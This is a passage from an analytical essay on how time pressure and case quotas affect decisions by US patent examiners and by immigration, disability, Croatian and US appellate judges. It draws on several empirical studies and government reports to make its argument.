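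In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) used a measure closer to patent validity. Drug companies usually patent an active ingredient first and later seek "secondary" patents on details such as the dose or the way patients take the drug. Secondary patents expire later, so they can delay cheaper generic versions. The study covers 3,313 secondary patents and 791 active-ingredient patents that the US Food and Drug Administration lists for approved drugs.

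More than 86 percent of the listed patents had a twin application at the European Patent Office, which applies similar legal tests but spends more on each application and has its examiners work in teams. A US patent is more likely to be invalid if the European office rejected its twin. The European office granted the twins of 84 percent of the secondary patents and 93 percent of the active-ingredient patents.

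Frakes and Wasserman used exact promotion dates to compare the year before each promotion with the year after. The share of an examiner's secondary patents that the European office also granted fell by 9.7 percentage points, and it had not been falling beforehand. For active-ingredient patents, the drop was 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. A shortage of time would produce this difference, because examiners have good tools for searching chemical structures and fairly clear rules for judging them. Litigation was a second, noisier measure. Secondary patents from the months after a promotion were litigated more often, though the increase was slightly delayed.

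After the drop, the European approval rate gradually returned to its earlier level within a year, even though the examiner's hours stayed reduced. A separate comparison also suggests that much of the effect is temporary. Examiners at GS-14 were about 10 points below those at GS-11, but three permanent drops of 9.7 points, one for each promotion between those grades, would have put them 29 points below. Examiners may learn to work within the shorter time, or they may relax for a while after a promotion, which would have little to do with hours.

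Frakes and Wasserman considered this second explanation and found that examiners with better European approval rates weren't promoted noticeably faster, so examiners had little reason to keep standards high before a promotion and drop them afterward. The two hours the office added in 2010 provide a better test, because examiners of every grade received them. European approval of secondary patents rose after the change, while approval of active-ingredient patents did not. Nobody's rank or signing authority had changed, so this is the best evidence in either study that time itself affects the quality of decisions.

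### A lower threshold or thinner evidence

Frakes and Wasserman found that obviousness rejections, which take the most time, fell the most and the most consistently as examiners were promoted. Their share of all rejections was 4.4 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7, against an average of 45 percent. Rejections for unpatentable subject matter or lack of usefulness, which require no search of older documents, did not decline. If promoted examiners had simply become more lenient, those rejections should have fallen too.

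Examiners also seem to have searched less. The examiner's share of the older documents listed on a granted patent fell by 4.0 percentage points, against an average of 55 percent. That is a small decline for an examiner who has lost half her hours. The measure is crude, though, because it leaves out refused applications and also changes when applicants list more documents of their own.

Lemley and Sampat also compared US decisions with European ones. New US examiners granted about 89 percent of the applications that the European office granted and 54 percent of those it rejected. Examiners with eight or more years of experience granted 12 percentage points more of the applications the European office rejected. They granted only 3 points more of those it granted, a difference that could be due to chance.

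If veterans had worse evidence and an unchanged threshold, the signal detection formulas imply that a 12-point rise in the second group's rate would come with a fall of about 7 points in the first group's, which the data rule out. The data are compatible with a lower threshold, which would have raised the first group's rate by about 5 points, and with a shorter search that ends in a grant by default, which would not have changed it. The comparison treats European rejection as a sign that an application was bad, though Lemley and Sampat were reluctant to take the European office as a gold standard.

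The drug study provides some evidence that examiners missed relevant documents rather than applied a lower standard. Promotion did less harm when the European office had acted first, so that the US examiner might have had its search report. More documents would have helped little if the only problem was a lower standard. Promotion also had only a small effect on active-ingredient patents, where searching is easier. This too suggests that missing evidence was the problem, although there may have been few bad applications of that kind for a lenient examiner to approve.

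Thinner evidence therefore fits these findings better than a generally lower threshold. The findings don't show whether examiners never found the older documents or found them and didn't spend the hours needed to build an obviousness argument. A European search report would help with either problem. Search logs might settle the question if they showed how often hurried examiners opened a damaging document and then left it out of their decision.

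### What more time would cost and save

Frakes and Wasserman estimated the effects of giving examiners 50 percent more time for one year's secondary drug applications, of which there are about 23,400. The increase is roughly the difference between the hours per application that GS-14 and GS-11 examiners get. The extra staff time would cost about $20 million.

The savings from fewer lawsuits would probably exceed that cost. The estimates imply that extra time would reduce litigation over the year's patents by 35 percent, or about 195 disputes, counting a lawsuit over two patents as two. Avoiding each dispute would save about $165,000 in present value, for a total of $32.2 million. The margin of error runs from $4.3 million to $46.5 million, so these savings alone might not cover the cost.

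The larger effect would be on drug prices. If examiners had 50 percent more time, their grant rate for drug patents would fall by 12.8 percentage points. Frakes and Wasserman simulated this by removing 12.8 percent of the listed secondary patents, chosen from those the European Patent Office had rejected, and found that the last patent on an average drug would expire 162 days sooner. Generic companies would have gained about two thirds of that time anyway by challenging patents in court. That leaves about 52 days per drug, or 16.9 years across the 119 drugs approved in a typical year.

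If generics halve the price of a drug with annual sales of $748 million, buyers gain an estimated $3.9 billion in present value. Most of this is money that drug companies would otherwise have collected. Society as a whole gains about $90 million, because some patients get drugs they would have gone without.

However, companies that expect to earn less may develop fewer drugs. Estimates of this response vary, and imply a loss of between 0.15 and 1.1 new drugs from the one-year change. If 1.1 drugs are lost, the benefit to buyers disappears if each would have been worth $3.5 billion to society after research costs. If 0.15 are lost, the equivalent figure is $26 billion per drug. If only the $90 million is counted as a gain, losing 1.1 drugs worth about $80 million each would cancel it. Frakes and Wasserman do not conclude whether the overall gains exceed the losses. The case for giving examiners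 more time is good if the aim is cheaper drugs or fewer lawsuits, but much less certain if it could mean fewer new drugs.

### The fiscal 2026 appraisal plan

The office has since asked examiners for more output. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, it changed how it rates them. Production and quality now each count for 40 percent of the rating, up from 30, while meeting deadlines counts for 10 percent, down from 30. To be rated "fully successful" on production, an examiner must now reach 100 percent of expected output, up from 95.

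The USPTO also cut the extra hours that examiners can claim. Examiners used to get an extra hour if the applicant submitted ten pages of references, but now they get it only if the applicant submits at least 50 references. For interviews with applicants, they get one hour per new or continued application unless a supervisor approves more.

The higher passing mark leaves an examiner who aims only to pass with 5 percent less time per application. GS-15 examiners lose more because the office also raised the number their hours are divided by, from 1.35 to 1.45. Together the two changes cut their time by about 12 percent, roughly as much as a typical promotion does.

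At the same time, supervisors must now check every first action by examiners with partial or full signing authority before it goes out. They check the independent claims, which define the invention on their own, and any dependent claims the examiner wants to allow. Supervisors must also review at least four pieces of each examiner's work in depth every quarter, up from two. In the earlier studies, examiners who received the top promotions lost both time and supervision. Under the new plan, senior examiners lose time but gain supervision, so if they issue more weak patents, looser supervision will be a much less likely explanation. If patent quality stays the same, the extra checks may be making up for the lost time.

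Production and quality formally have equal weight in examiners' appraisals, but the office measures production far more precisely. GAO found in 2025 that supervisors' quality reviews probably overstate how well examiners perform. If most examiners score well on quality, the production score will have more influence on who gets a better rating. The office put more emphasis on quality in fiscal 2021, but GAO found that the office had never evaluated whether this improved patents.

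### Results so far

The backlog of unexamined applications has fallen, but it started falling before the new plan. Squires (2026), the office's director, testified that it went from almost 838,000 in January 2025 to 788,229 at the end of September 2025. USPTO (2026) reported 776,995 in early April 2026, and GAO's November 2026 report, *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, puts it at about 756,000 in August. The backlog shrank by about 6,000 applications a month before the plan and about 3,000 a month after it. With a month left in the fiscal year, it was still about 68,000 above the office's target of 688,000.

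This backlog includes only applications awaiting a first decision. The average wait for a final decision grew by 11 percent between January 2025 and August 2026, according to GAO. Requests for continued examination, which applicants file after a final rejection, have also risen sharply, and Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* attributes this partly to the office's progress on new applications. Examiners who issue more first decisions will have more applicants contesting them some months later. Some of the work has probably moved to a later queue, and examiners also earn the most credit for first decisions.

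There is little evidence on quality. In April 2026, the office announced that it was exceeding all its targets for legally correct decisions, but it gave no percentages. The patent examiners' union and former officials were among those who told GAO that the push to reduce the backlog could lower quality and keep attrition high. Examiners were leaving at a rate of 7.6 percent a year in August 2026, compared with 2.9 percent in fiscal 2020. GAO thinks that at that rate the office is unlikely to reach its longer-term goal of under 599,000 unexamined applications before 2031.

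The allowance rate has fallen, whereas the promotion studies would predict a rise. Crouch (2026), in *The Real-Time View*, reported in March that it had dipped to 75 percent of the applications resolved in a month. That figure covers every application that was patented or abandoned during the month, many of which would have received their first action before the plan took effect. Supervisors' new checks might also be making senior examiners stricter, and the rate would fall without any change in examiners' standards if many applicants abandoned old cases.

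At around the same time, the office also cut training and expanded its use of AI search tools, which could let an examiner find more in fewer hours. It is now looking to AI agents as well, and its acting commissioner for patents has said that they could shorten the review process to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). In fiscal 2026, the office also began to direct quality reviews toward areas of examination with unusual statistics, which may discourage examiners from granting far more or far less often than their colleagues.

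The higher passing mark applied to all examiners at once, so no group stayed under the old one for comparison. The best available test is probably to compare GS-15 examiners with GS-14 examiners. Both groups face the higher mark and the new checks on first actions, but only the GS-15s had their factor raised, which cut their time per application by another 7 percent. If their patents start to fare worse at the European Patent Office than the GS-14s' patents, the lost time would be the likely cause. European decisions on those inventions may take years.

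## Judges given case-completion quotas

Judges with a quota of completed cases get the same credit for a case that closes in minutes as for one that takes days, whereas patent examiners get more hours for complex technologies. The quota may therefore influence how judges close a case as well as how long they spend on it. In 2018, the US Justice Department set such a quota for its immigration judges, who decide whether people the government wants to deport may stay, for instance because they qualify for asylum. The department employs these judges, and the attorney general can overturn their decisions.

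### The 2018 immigration quota

When the department announced the quota, more than 650,000 cases were waiting, and GAO had recommended completion goals the year before. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists three requirements for a satisfactory rating. A judge had to complete at least 700 cases a year, have fewer than 15 percent of her decisions sent back by the Board of Immigration Appeals, and meet at least half of six deadlines for particular kinds of cases and motions. According to CBS News' *Trump imposes production quotas for immigration judges*, a judge who completed between 560 and 700 cases would be rated "needs improvement", and one who completed fewer would be rated unsatisfactory.

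The department had published completion goals before, but it didn't discipline judges who missed them. Now a poor rating could block a promotion or help to justify a firing. The fastest judges already met the quota, and the average judge, who completed 678 cases a year, was only 3 percent short of it. Judges far below that average had to speed up a lot.

The 15 percent limit can safeguard quality only where someone can appeal. The quickest way to close a case, ordering removal (deportation) when a person misses a hearing, allows no direct appeal. The judge may issue that order without considering the claim. The person can ask the judge to rescind it, but only on narrow grounds.

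### Removal orders before and after the quota

Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues used federal records to compare decisions before and after October 1, 2018, when the quota took effect. They kept only the 335 judges who heard cases in both the year before and the year after, so hiring and retirement can't explain the results. They used an interrupted time series design to test whether the removal rate jumped when the policy began.

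Judges issued removal orders in people's absence at 13.4 percent of hearings in the year before the quota and 18.3 percent in the year after. Removal orders on the merits, which judges issue after considering the claim, rose from 30.7 to 38.8 percent of cases.

The mix of cases was also changing, so the researchers paired each decision made under the quota with earlier decisions by the same judge in the same place. The paired cases also had to match on the person's nationality and language, and on whether the person had a lawyer, had applied for asylum and was in detention. After matching, the increase was about 1 percentage point for removals in absence and 2.2 points for removals on the merits. Most of the raw increase therefore probably came from the change in the mix of cases.

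Blasingame and colleagues estimate that judges issued about 5,000 extra removal orders in absentia and nearly 7,000 on the merits in the first year. The merits figure must include many people in detention. Judges were ordering the removal of fewer than 2,000 non-detained people on the merits each month, and a 2.2-point increase among those cases would add fewer than 1,500 orders a year.

Matching cases on whether people had lawyers may also hide part of the quota's effect. If hurried judges allow less time to find a lawyer, more people will go without one and lose. Comparing people without lawyers only to others without lawyers leaves out those losses.

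The timing suggests that the quota caused the jump. The jump appears even when the comparison covers only two months on either side of the start date, and the researchers found smaller jumps when they tested other start dates. Judges also differed considerably in how they responded. The table gives the changes after matching, in percentage points. Party comes from voter registration records, which list 51 percent of the judges as Democrats and 30 percent as Republicans.

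| Judges | Removal in absence | Removal on the merits |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.0 | +2.2 |
| Democrats | +1.6 | +3.6 |
| Republicans | no clear change | no clear change |
| Women | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Former legal aid lawyers | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| Never worked in immigration enforcement | +1.4 | +4.1 |

Latino judges' decisions changed most, by 7 points for removals ordered in the person's absence and 10 points for removals on the merits, but the matched data included few Latino judges.

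### Pressure to finish or pressure to please

Judges may have ordered more removals because they had to finish more cases, or because they believed the administration wanted removals and could now punish them for granting too many claims. Blasingame and colleagues favor the political explanation. In their view, judges whose decisions already matched the administration's wishes had little reason to change, while judges who had been granting more claims had to adjust or risk their careers.

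The need to finish cases explains the removals in absence at least as well. An order against someone who isn't there counts toward the 700 completions and is unlikely to count toward the 15 percent, so even a judge with no interest in immigration policy would have had good reason to issue more of them instead of rescheduling. Former prosecutors and military veterans also issued more of these orders, which the researchers hadn't expected because they thought such judges were already close to the administration's position.

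However, this measure counts removal orders as a share of all hearings, including those that people attended. If more people stayed away after October 2018, the rate would have risen even if judges had treated each absence as before. The way court managers schedule hearings can cause absences. *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (Gonzalez and Mayes-Osterman, 2026) describes "mega" hearings, at which one judge gets dozens or hundreds of cases in a day. Courts held more than 1,300 of these in June 2026, almost three times as many as a year earlier. Many people now get little more than a month's notice, down from about six months, and more of them have missed their hearings than ever before. A similar but smaller change in 2018 could account for part of the one-point rise, but it would not easily explain why Democratic judges changed more than Republican ones.

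The gap between judges of different parties is the main evidence for political pressure, but it also has other possible explanations. Democratic judges had probably been granting more claims, which left them more room to become stricter. They may also have been slower, so the quota would have put more pressure on them. The published results divide judges by party and background but not by how many cases they had been completing, which would be more informative. If judges who already completed 900 cases a year changed as much as those who completed 500, the need to complete more cases could hardly explain the change.

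Having less evidence could also have led judges to order more removals on the merits. Asylum applicants have to prove their claims, so refusal is the default, and in the search model a judge with less time refuses more people without changing her standard. But this should have affected Republican judges too, unless they were already fast enough to ignore the quota. The results also conflict with the laboratory finding that hurried people favor their usual choice more strongly. Lenient judges moved toward their stricter colleagues, when that finding would have had them become more lenient.

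The 15 percent limit better explains the merits decisions. Trump administration appointees held a large majority on the Board of Immigration Appeals, so a judge could expect the board to review a grant more harshly than a removal order. A judge who thought only about her rating would therefore have leaned toward removal in close cases, as Hübert's model predicts, and her decisions would have looked the same as those of a judge who wanted to please the president.

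The administration's wishes had been clear since 2017, but removals jumped when judges' ratings began to depend on output and reversals. It seems most likely that the need to finish cases raised removals of people absent from their hearings, and that fear of the reviewers raised removals on the merits. The study didn't measure which people qualified to stay, so it can't show how many of the additional removal orders were wrong.

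### Faster courts without an individual quota

The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), the part of the Justice Department that runs the immigration courts, revoked the quota in October 2021. It has not reinstated the quota, but it has since set targets for whole courts. A September 2025 memorandum, *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures* (Owen, 2025), directed each court to complete 95 percent of new cases within a year, or within 60 days if the person is detained. Courts should also finish 95 percent of merits hearings on the first scheduled date, which gives judges a reason not to adjourn for more evidence.

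Owen, acting director of the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), wrote that the office was not reinstating individual performance measures for judges "at the present time" and objected to the word "quotas" for the 2018 plan. Owen considered the old requirement of 700 cases a year easy to reach, because judges had completed an average of about 958 each in fiscal 2024 with no such requirement. That average doesn't show whether 700 was reasonable in 2018, since "completed" cases can include dismissals as well as full decisions on asylum claims.

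The memorandum applies the one-year target only to new cases and to those that return to the court, so courts could meet it by hearing new cases first and leaving people in the old queue to wait longer. AILA, the association of immigration lawyers, overlooks this when it calls the target mathematically impossible because the average pending case had already waited 636 days by December 2025. Jennifer Peyton, whom the administration had fired as a Chicago immigration judge, made the more practical complaint in The Indiana Lawyer's *Immigration courts given 'performance metrics'* that the courts don't have enough staff.

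Output has still risen sharply. EOIR (2026) reported nearly 974,000 completed cases in fiscal 2026, the most in its history, and a backlog more than 678,000 cases smaller than in January 2025. The asylum denial rate rose over the same period, reaching 94 percent in June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), which draws on court records.

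Part of this comes from new judges. TRAC counted 279 judges who were fired or resigned in fiscal 2025 and 2026, equal to 38 percent of those serving at the end of fiscal 2024. But judges who stayed also became more likely to deny asylum. Of 130 who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal 2021 to 2026, three quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and their denial rates rose by an average of 33 percentage points. Judges said in *Deportations Are Spiking. Judges Say Their Hands Are Being Forced* (Katz, 2026) that the mass firings were influencing outcomes.

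This makes the political explanation of the 2018 results more believable, because it suggests that judges may shift toward what their employer wants even without a quota. But it is weak evidence on its own, because the comparison starts in 2021 and the asylum grant rate had already fallen from over 50 percent to 32 percent by the end of the Biden administration. The law and the mix of applicants may also have changed.

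### Disability judges and the 500-case expectation

The Social Security Administration has a similar history of counting its judges' decisions, but those judges say haste has the opposite effect and leads them to approve claims.

In 2007, the Social Security Administration began expecting its judges to decide 500 to 700 cases a year. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021) reports that the agency kept no record of how it chose that range. Agency officials told GAO that most judges had already been deciding 500 cases a year, but GAO found that only 34 to 43 percent had done so in the three preceding years, including judges who worked only part of the year.

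The agency then left the expectation unchanged while the files grew. The average file had 166 pages in fiscal 2008 and 940 in fiscal 2020. A judge who decided 500 cases in 2020 and read every file in full would have read 470,000 pages, or about 1,900 on each of 250 working days. Some of those pages are duplicates, and staff help prepare the files, but judges clearly had far less time per page than before.

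Disability judges have more protection than immigration judges. The agency can't formally appraise them, and it must persuade an independent board that it has good cause to remove one. From 2008 to 2020, it reprimanded 48 judges over productivity and removed two of them. Judges who wanted to work from home had to schedule an average of 50 hearings a month, and most of the groups of judges GAO spoke to saw losing that privilege as the main penalty for falling behind.

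In 2013, the judges' union sued the agency, arguing that the expectation was an illegal quota. Randall Frye, the union's president and a disability judge, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that when goals are too high, "the easy way out is to pay the case". He said an approval ran to perhaps three pages and a refusal to 15 to 20. Michael Astrue, who had recently left as head of the agency, replied that the union simply didn't want its members to be accountable.

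Seven years later, GAO surveyed the 58 judges without management duties in six hearing offices, and 54 replied. Forty-seven said the annual expectation was too high, and the same number said the agency emphasized productivity too much. Thirty-four thought the agency put about the right emphasis on quality, and 17 thought it put too little. In group discussions, one judge said that under a constant push for numbers "more decisions will be favorable because they are quicker". Another reported feeling forced to cut corners.

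### What the judges' testimony can establish

Judges know which parts of their work they skip, so their accounts of this deserve weight. In GAO's discussions with judges, some said that a long day of hearings left them too tired to catch everything. Others pointed out that holding another hearing to obtain missing evidence earned no credit toward their annual quota. This gives judges a direct incentive to decide on whatever is already in the file.

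Many judges also protected their decisions by working longer. In the survey, 38 of the 54 said they had worked unpaid hours or given up annual leave in the previous year. Ash and MacLeod found something similar among state supreme court judges, who kept up work that nobody rewarded. The surveyed judges' extra hours may have kept some of the pressure from affecting claimants.

The judges' accounts are much weaker evidence that haste raised the grant rate. The six offices were not a random sample, GAO says the results don't apply to all disability judges, and the union had an interest in a lower expectation. No one identified a case in which haste led to an approval. Frye had never approved a claim to save time and couldn't name a judge who had. But a judge could favor approval without noticing, by accepting evidence for it a little sooner than evidence for a refusal.

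Frye said that other judges, by contrast, had reported not reviewing all the evidence or developing cases as they should. Since a claimant without proof loses, an undeveloped case would usually end in a wrong refusal. The union's complaint therefore implies that quotas would lead to both more grants and more refusals, and a change in the overall grant rate would show only the net effect.

Approving a claim also saves a judge less time than the page counts suggest, because staff attorneys and paralegals write most of the decisions. The judge still has to give them instructions and correct the draft, and 39 of the 54 judges said the quality of the drafting greatly affected whether they met the expectation. A longer refusal probably takes more of a judge's time, but not five times as much.

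In fiscal 2023, judges who approved nearly everyone decided fewer cases than their colleagues, which is rough evidence that approvals don't save much time. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, the 12 judges with the highest grant rates decided an average of 231 cases each, compared with 267 for their office colleagues. The 12 with the lowest rates decided 221, compared with 256. Both groups were about 14 percent below their colleagues. The Inspector General's office saw a tendency toward fewer decisions only among the strict judges, but nine of the 12 lenient ones were also below their office's average.

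These 24 judges were unusual, some may have had other duties, and the agency set no minimum that year. A better test would follow ordinary judges through a year when the 500-case expectation applied. It would support the testimony if judges who were behind on cases in August began approving more of the well-documented claims. The long-term trend doesn't support the testimony, because the number of judges who approved more than 70 percent of claims fell by two thirds between fiscal 2010 and 2023, even though the expectation applied for most of that time. But the agency also introduced training and focused reviews of judges' decisions during that period, so the trend doesn't rule out an effect of haste.

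### Croatian judges at the end of the month

Researchers can detect haste from a judge's calendar even if no one admits to it. Croatia gives each judge an annual target in points, with more points for complex cases, and court presidents check progress every month. A judge who repeatedly falls below 80 percent of the target can lose her post, and one who exceeds it improves her chances of promotion. In *Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes*, Chen and Nagarathinam examined about 4.1 million civil and commercial suits that Croatian courts decided between 2010 and 2016.

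Judges closed more cases just before the monthly check. On the second-to-last day of the month they closed about 60 percent more than on an average day, and on the last day about twice as many. The surge appeared every year, at each level of court and across case types. Judges also issued these end-of-month decisions sooner after the final hearing.

Chen and Nagarathinam tested whether the decisions were worse by comparing cases from the last ten days of the month with earlier ones. About 4.3 percent of all decisions led to an appeal. The late decisions were about 9 percent more likely to lead to one, a difference of 0.4 percentage points, or one extra appeal for every 250 decisions.

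Judges choose which cases to close near the deadline, so those cases may have been more contentious. Chen and Nagarathinam argue against this, reasoning that a judge who needs to raise her count would save easy cases for the deadline, and losers seldom appeal easy cases. If judges had saved hard cases instead, the cases closed near the deadline should have taken longer after the final hearing, but they took less time.

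These arguments help, but Croatian judges' quotas are measured in points rather than cases, so a judge who is behind gains more from finishing one complex trial than one routine debt claim. The losers of complex trials may well appeal more often. The researchers report that the difference in appeals hardly changes when they account for the month, weekday, week and year, but none of those factors describes the case. It is more reassuring that the difference also appears when they compare each judge's late decisions with the same judge's earlier ones, and among cases in which both sides had lawyers.

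Chen and Nagarathinam matched the suits to company accounts and found that the sued firms' profits were about a third lower after a late ruling than after an earlier one. They estimate that profits rose after the case closed at firms with earlier rulings but stayed roughly flat at firms with late rulings. The two groups had shown no such difference before the rulings.

Haste alone seems unlikely to explain a one-third drop in average profit. If rulings made late in the month are only slightly more likely to be appealed, few of them can be seriously worse, and those few would have to cause enormous losses to lower the average that much. The estimate also uses the logarithm of profit plus one, which makes a move from zero to a small profit look like a huge percentage gain. Some of the defendants' losses may also have been gains for plaintiffs. The study doesn't report who won, so judges may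 have ruled for plaintiffs more often late in the month, rightly or wrongly.

The surge is the firmest finding, and it shows that judges pay close attention to the monthly check. The shorter gap after the final hearing suggests that the check leads them to spend less time on some decisions. Finding out whether the quota makes them decide more cases over a whole year would require comparing them with judges who have no quota.

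### Why the direction differs

Patent examiners grant more applications when hurried, immigration judges ordered more removals under a quota, and disability judges say they approve more claims when rushed. The conjecture that people under pressure tend to do the least work likely to survive review can explain all three results, at least in outline. Because the immigration judges became harder on applicants, a general drop in standards doesn't account for the whole pattern.

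Removal in absence supports the conjecture most clearly. It is clear from the rules alone that this is the easiest way to close a case when someone misses a hearing, so the prediction doesn't depend on seeing the results first. Similarly, a disability judge can normally dismiss a case when the claimant fails to appear, and the dismissal counts toward the expectation. During the pandemic, the agency told judges to reschedule instead, and judges in nine of GAO's 13 discussion groups mentioned the loss of dismissals when explaining why they were deciding fewer cases. The option that takes the least work therefore doesn't always favor disability claimants, since a hurried judge has reason to dismiss an absent claimant's case as well as to approve a claimant whose file is complete.

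The removals on the merits are a weaker test of the conjecture. Nobody has published how long immigration judges take to grant or refuse a claim, so the only basis for predicting removal is how reviewers were expected to respond. If expected review can be used as the explanation whenever the amount of work is unknown, the conjecture will fit almost any result. Here it also makes the same prediction as political pressure, because the administration had chosen most of the reviewers. The Croatian study doesn't resolve this because it doesn't break down outcomes by date.

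Separating the two explanations would require an administration that wanted fewer removals and kept the same quota, but the Biden administration abolished the quota. It also encouraged government lawyers to agree to dismiss low-priority cases. A dismissal counts as a completion, like a removal order, so the quickest way for a judge to complete those cases was to dismiss them.

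## Judges whose caseloads changed suddenly

The 2018 immigration quota required judges to finish more cases, put their jobs at risk if they didn't, and came from an administration that wanted more removals. Any of these could have changed their decisions. When a court suddenly receives thousands of extra cases from elsewhere, its judges also have more cases to finish, but nobody has set them a new target or hinted at the outcome they should prefer. If their decisions change, the heavier caseload is more likely to be the cause.

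Comparing a court's decisions before and after its caseload rises works best when researchers exclude the added cases. These are often weaker or simpler than the old ones, which would change the court's grant rate even if its judges had unlimited time. Comparing the court with similar ones whose caseloads stayed the same also helps. Even then, a larger caseload doesn't necessarily mean less time for each case, since judges can work longer, cancel oral arguments or let the backlog grow.

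### A flood of immigration appeals

In February 2002, the US attorney general promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals. The board began to let a single member decide most cases, often without giving reasons, and its output soon doubled. People who lost there could go to the federal appeals court for their region, or circuit, and far more of them did. Most lived in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, or in the Ninth, which covers the western states.

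Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, treated this surge as a natural experiment. Caseloads rose by more than 40 percent in the two circuits but changed little in other circuits. Huang excluded the immigration cases and studied civil appeals, in which the loser of an ordinary lawsuit, such as a contract or copyright dispute, asks the circuit court to overturn a trial court's ruling. Immigration appeals bypass the trial courts, so the surge could not have affected the quality of the trial judges' rulings.

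Before the surge, the Second Circuit reversed about 10 percent of civil rulings and the Ninth about 13 percent, including those they overturned only in part or sent back. Three years into the surge, both rates were about 4 percentage points lower, after allowing for changes in other circuits. Huang estimated drops of between 3.6 and 6.7 points after excluding litigants without lawyers and then cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers were busy with immigration appeals.

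An earlier shortage of judges provides a second test of the effect of caseload. Between 1996 and 1998, five of the Second Circuit's 13 seats fell vacant and the Senate left them empty. Reversals dropped, then rebounded once four new judges arrived in 1998. Politics can't easily explain both changes, because the court shifted toward Democratic appointees each time. Most of the judges who left were Republican appointees, and all the new ones were Democratic appointees.

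In the neighboring Third Circuit, reversals stayed roughly level through both episodes. The number of civil appeals in the two circuits with surging caseloads kept declining as slowly as it did elsewhere, so there is no sign that an influx of weak appeals lowered the reversal rate.

### Why an overloaded court might reverse less

A trial court's ruling stands unless the appellant shows an error, so the search model predicts fewer reversals when judges have less time. But Huang quotes an appeals judge, Ruggero Aldisert, who warned that colleagues may let a ruling stand because "a reversal will require a time-consuming, researched opinion". Other judges may more readily refuse to consider an argument that the appellant failed to raise at trial. Huang's data cover whole courts, not individual judges, and can't distinguish between these possibilities.

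Huang points out that reversing less may also be sensible. Appeals judges' main advantage over trial judges is time to study the case. If they lose that time, they are more likely to replace a correct ruling with a wrong one, so they should defer to the trial judge more.

The signal detection formulas show how large this effect could be. Suppose 15 percent of appeals deserve to succeed and the court uses the threshold that produces the fewest errors. If d′ falls from 2 to 1.4, that threshold rises from 0.87 to 1.24 and the reversal rate falls from 10.9 to 6.7 percent, a drop about as large as the one Huang found. Errors still increase from 9.3 to 12.8 percent of all appeals, and the share of deserving appellants who win drops from 55 to 29 percent. Ordering these judges to reverse as often as before would cause even more errors, because they would overturn more rulings without knowing any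 more about them.

### Lavie's reading and a judge's reply

Lavie (2016), in *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure*, studied the same surge but drew a different conclusion about the Ninth Circuit. In Lavie's account, the Second Circuit took longer to decide cases and reversed fewer of them, while judges in the Ninth saved effort by dissenting less and handled the pressure better. Lavie attributes the difference to the Ninth's flexible procedures and the Second's attachment to safeguards such as oral argument in nearly every case.

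The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog attributes the disagreement to how each author estimated what reversal rates would have been without the surge. Reversals were already rising beforehand, partly because the Second Circuit was recovering from its shortage of judges, and Huang's estimates grow from about 4 points to more than 5 assuming that rise would have continued. Rates also vary considerably from year to year. By the blog's count, the Second Circuit's rate went from under 3 percent to over 11 percent during 2005, a jump so large that it may reflect a change in how clerks recorded outcomes. Huang counted reversals and remands (cases sent back) together because circuits use the two labels inconsistently.

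In *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation*, Newman (2017), a former chief judge of the Second Circuit, defended the court against Lavie's charge that its decisions had got worse. Newman accepted Lavie's estimate that the civil reversal rate fell by 1.3 percentage points, but thought the most likely reason was a slight change in the mix of cases. Newman also objected that a lower reversal rate doesn't show whether decisions got worse, and that Lavie hadn't identified any ruling the court should have overturned.

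Newman also disputes Aldisert's claim about writing. A court can reverse on one good argument, but to uphold a ruling it has to answer all the appellant's main arguments. Newman's examples of reversals take 3 to 7 pages, and the examples of rulings upheld take 20 to 35. Newman picked the examples, but the reasoning is sound, and it weakens the idea that judges uphold rulings to avoid writing. It weakens the search explanation less, because a judge who wants to reverse still has to find the one good argument. Since judges disagree about which outcome takes less work, the surge is a poor test of the conjecture that pressure favors the easiest decision likely to survive review.

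Newman's most useful evidence is a hand count of the court's calendars. Filings in the Second Circuit rose by 66 percent between 2001 and 2005. But the number of cases panels considered rose by only 16 percent, from 1,325 in the term that began in August 2000 to 1,531 four years later, because most of the immigration appeals were still waiting. The court did not start sending them to panels in bulk until the end of September 2005. Each time a judge sat, she had about 17 percent more cases than before.

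If judges worked the same hours, they had about 15 percent less time per case. In the search model, searching 15 percent less reduces the errors found by at most 15 percent, because judges find the most errors in the first hours. In a court that reverses 10 percent of rulings, the reversal rate would therefore fall by at most 1.5 points. Only Lavie's estimate is within that limit. Huang's larger estimate would make sense if reading briefs and writing decisions take a fixed amount of time, so that the whole loss comes out of searching, or if judges also raised their threshold for reversing. But the two estimates are closer than they look, because the margin of error around Huang's figure for the Second Circuit runs from roughly 1 to 6 points.

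Lavie's explanation of why the circuits differed is harder to support. Two courts can differ for many reasons besides their procedures, and the Ninth did not do better on every measure. Newman reports that the Second Circuit's pending appeals from federal agencies, nearly all of them immigration cases, fell from 4,924 at the end of 2004 to 732 in mid-2016. The Ninth's fell from 6,509 to 4,890.

### Extra registrars in Israel

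In 2012, the Israeli courts tried evening hearings. They appointed six senior registrars, who have a judge's powers in small civil cases, to two of the country's six districts, Central and Jerusalem. Officials chose these districts because their main courthouses had shops, parking and security guards nearby at night, a reason unrelated to how well the judges worked. The number of civil cases per judge fell by 12 percent in one district and 16 percent in the other, and hardly changed in the remaining four.

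Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, used the appointments to study what judges do when their caseloads shrink. They sampled about 2,000 small claims, which courts assign to judges at random and in which people almost never have lawyers. Half the cases ended in 2011, before the registrars arrived, and half in 2014. They excluded cases the registrars decided.

| Outcome, 2011 → 2014 | Two districts with registrars | Four other districts |
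|---|---|---|
| Decided on the merits | 20% → 42% | 21% → 21% |
| Settled | 38% → 30% | 48% → 49% |
| Judge wrote a ruling instead of giving it orally | 46% → 66% | 52% → 54% |
| Average length of ruling | 1.4 → 2.5 pages | 1.6 → 1.5 pages |
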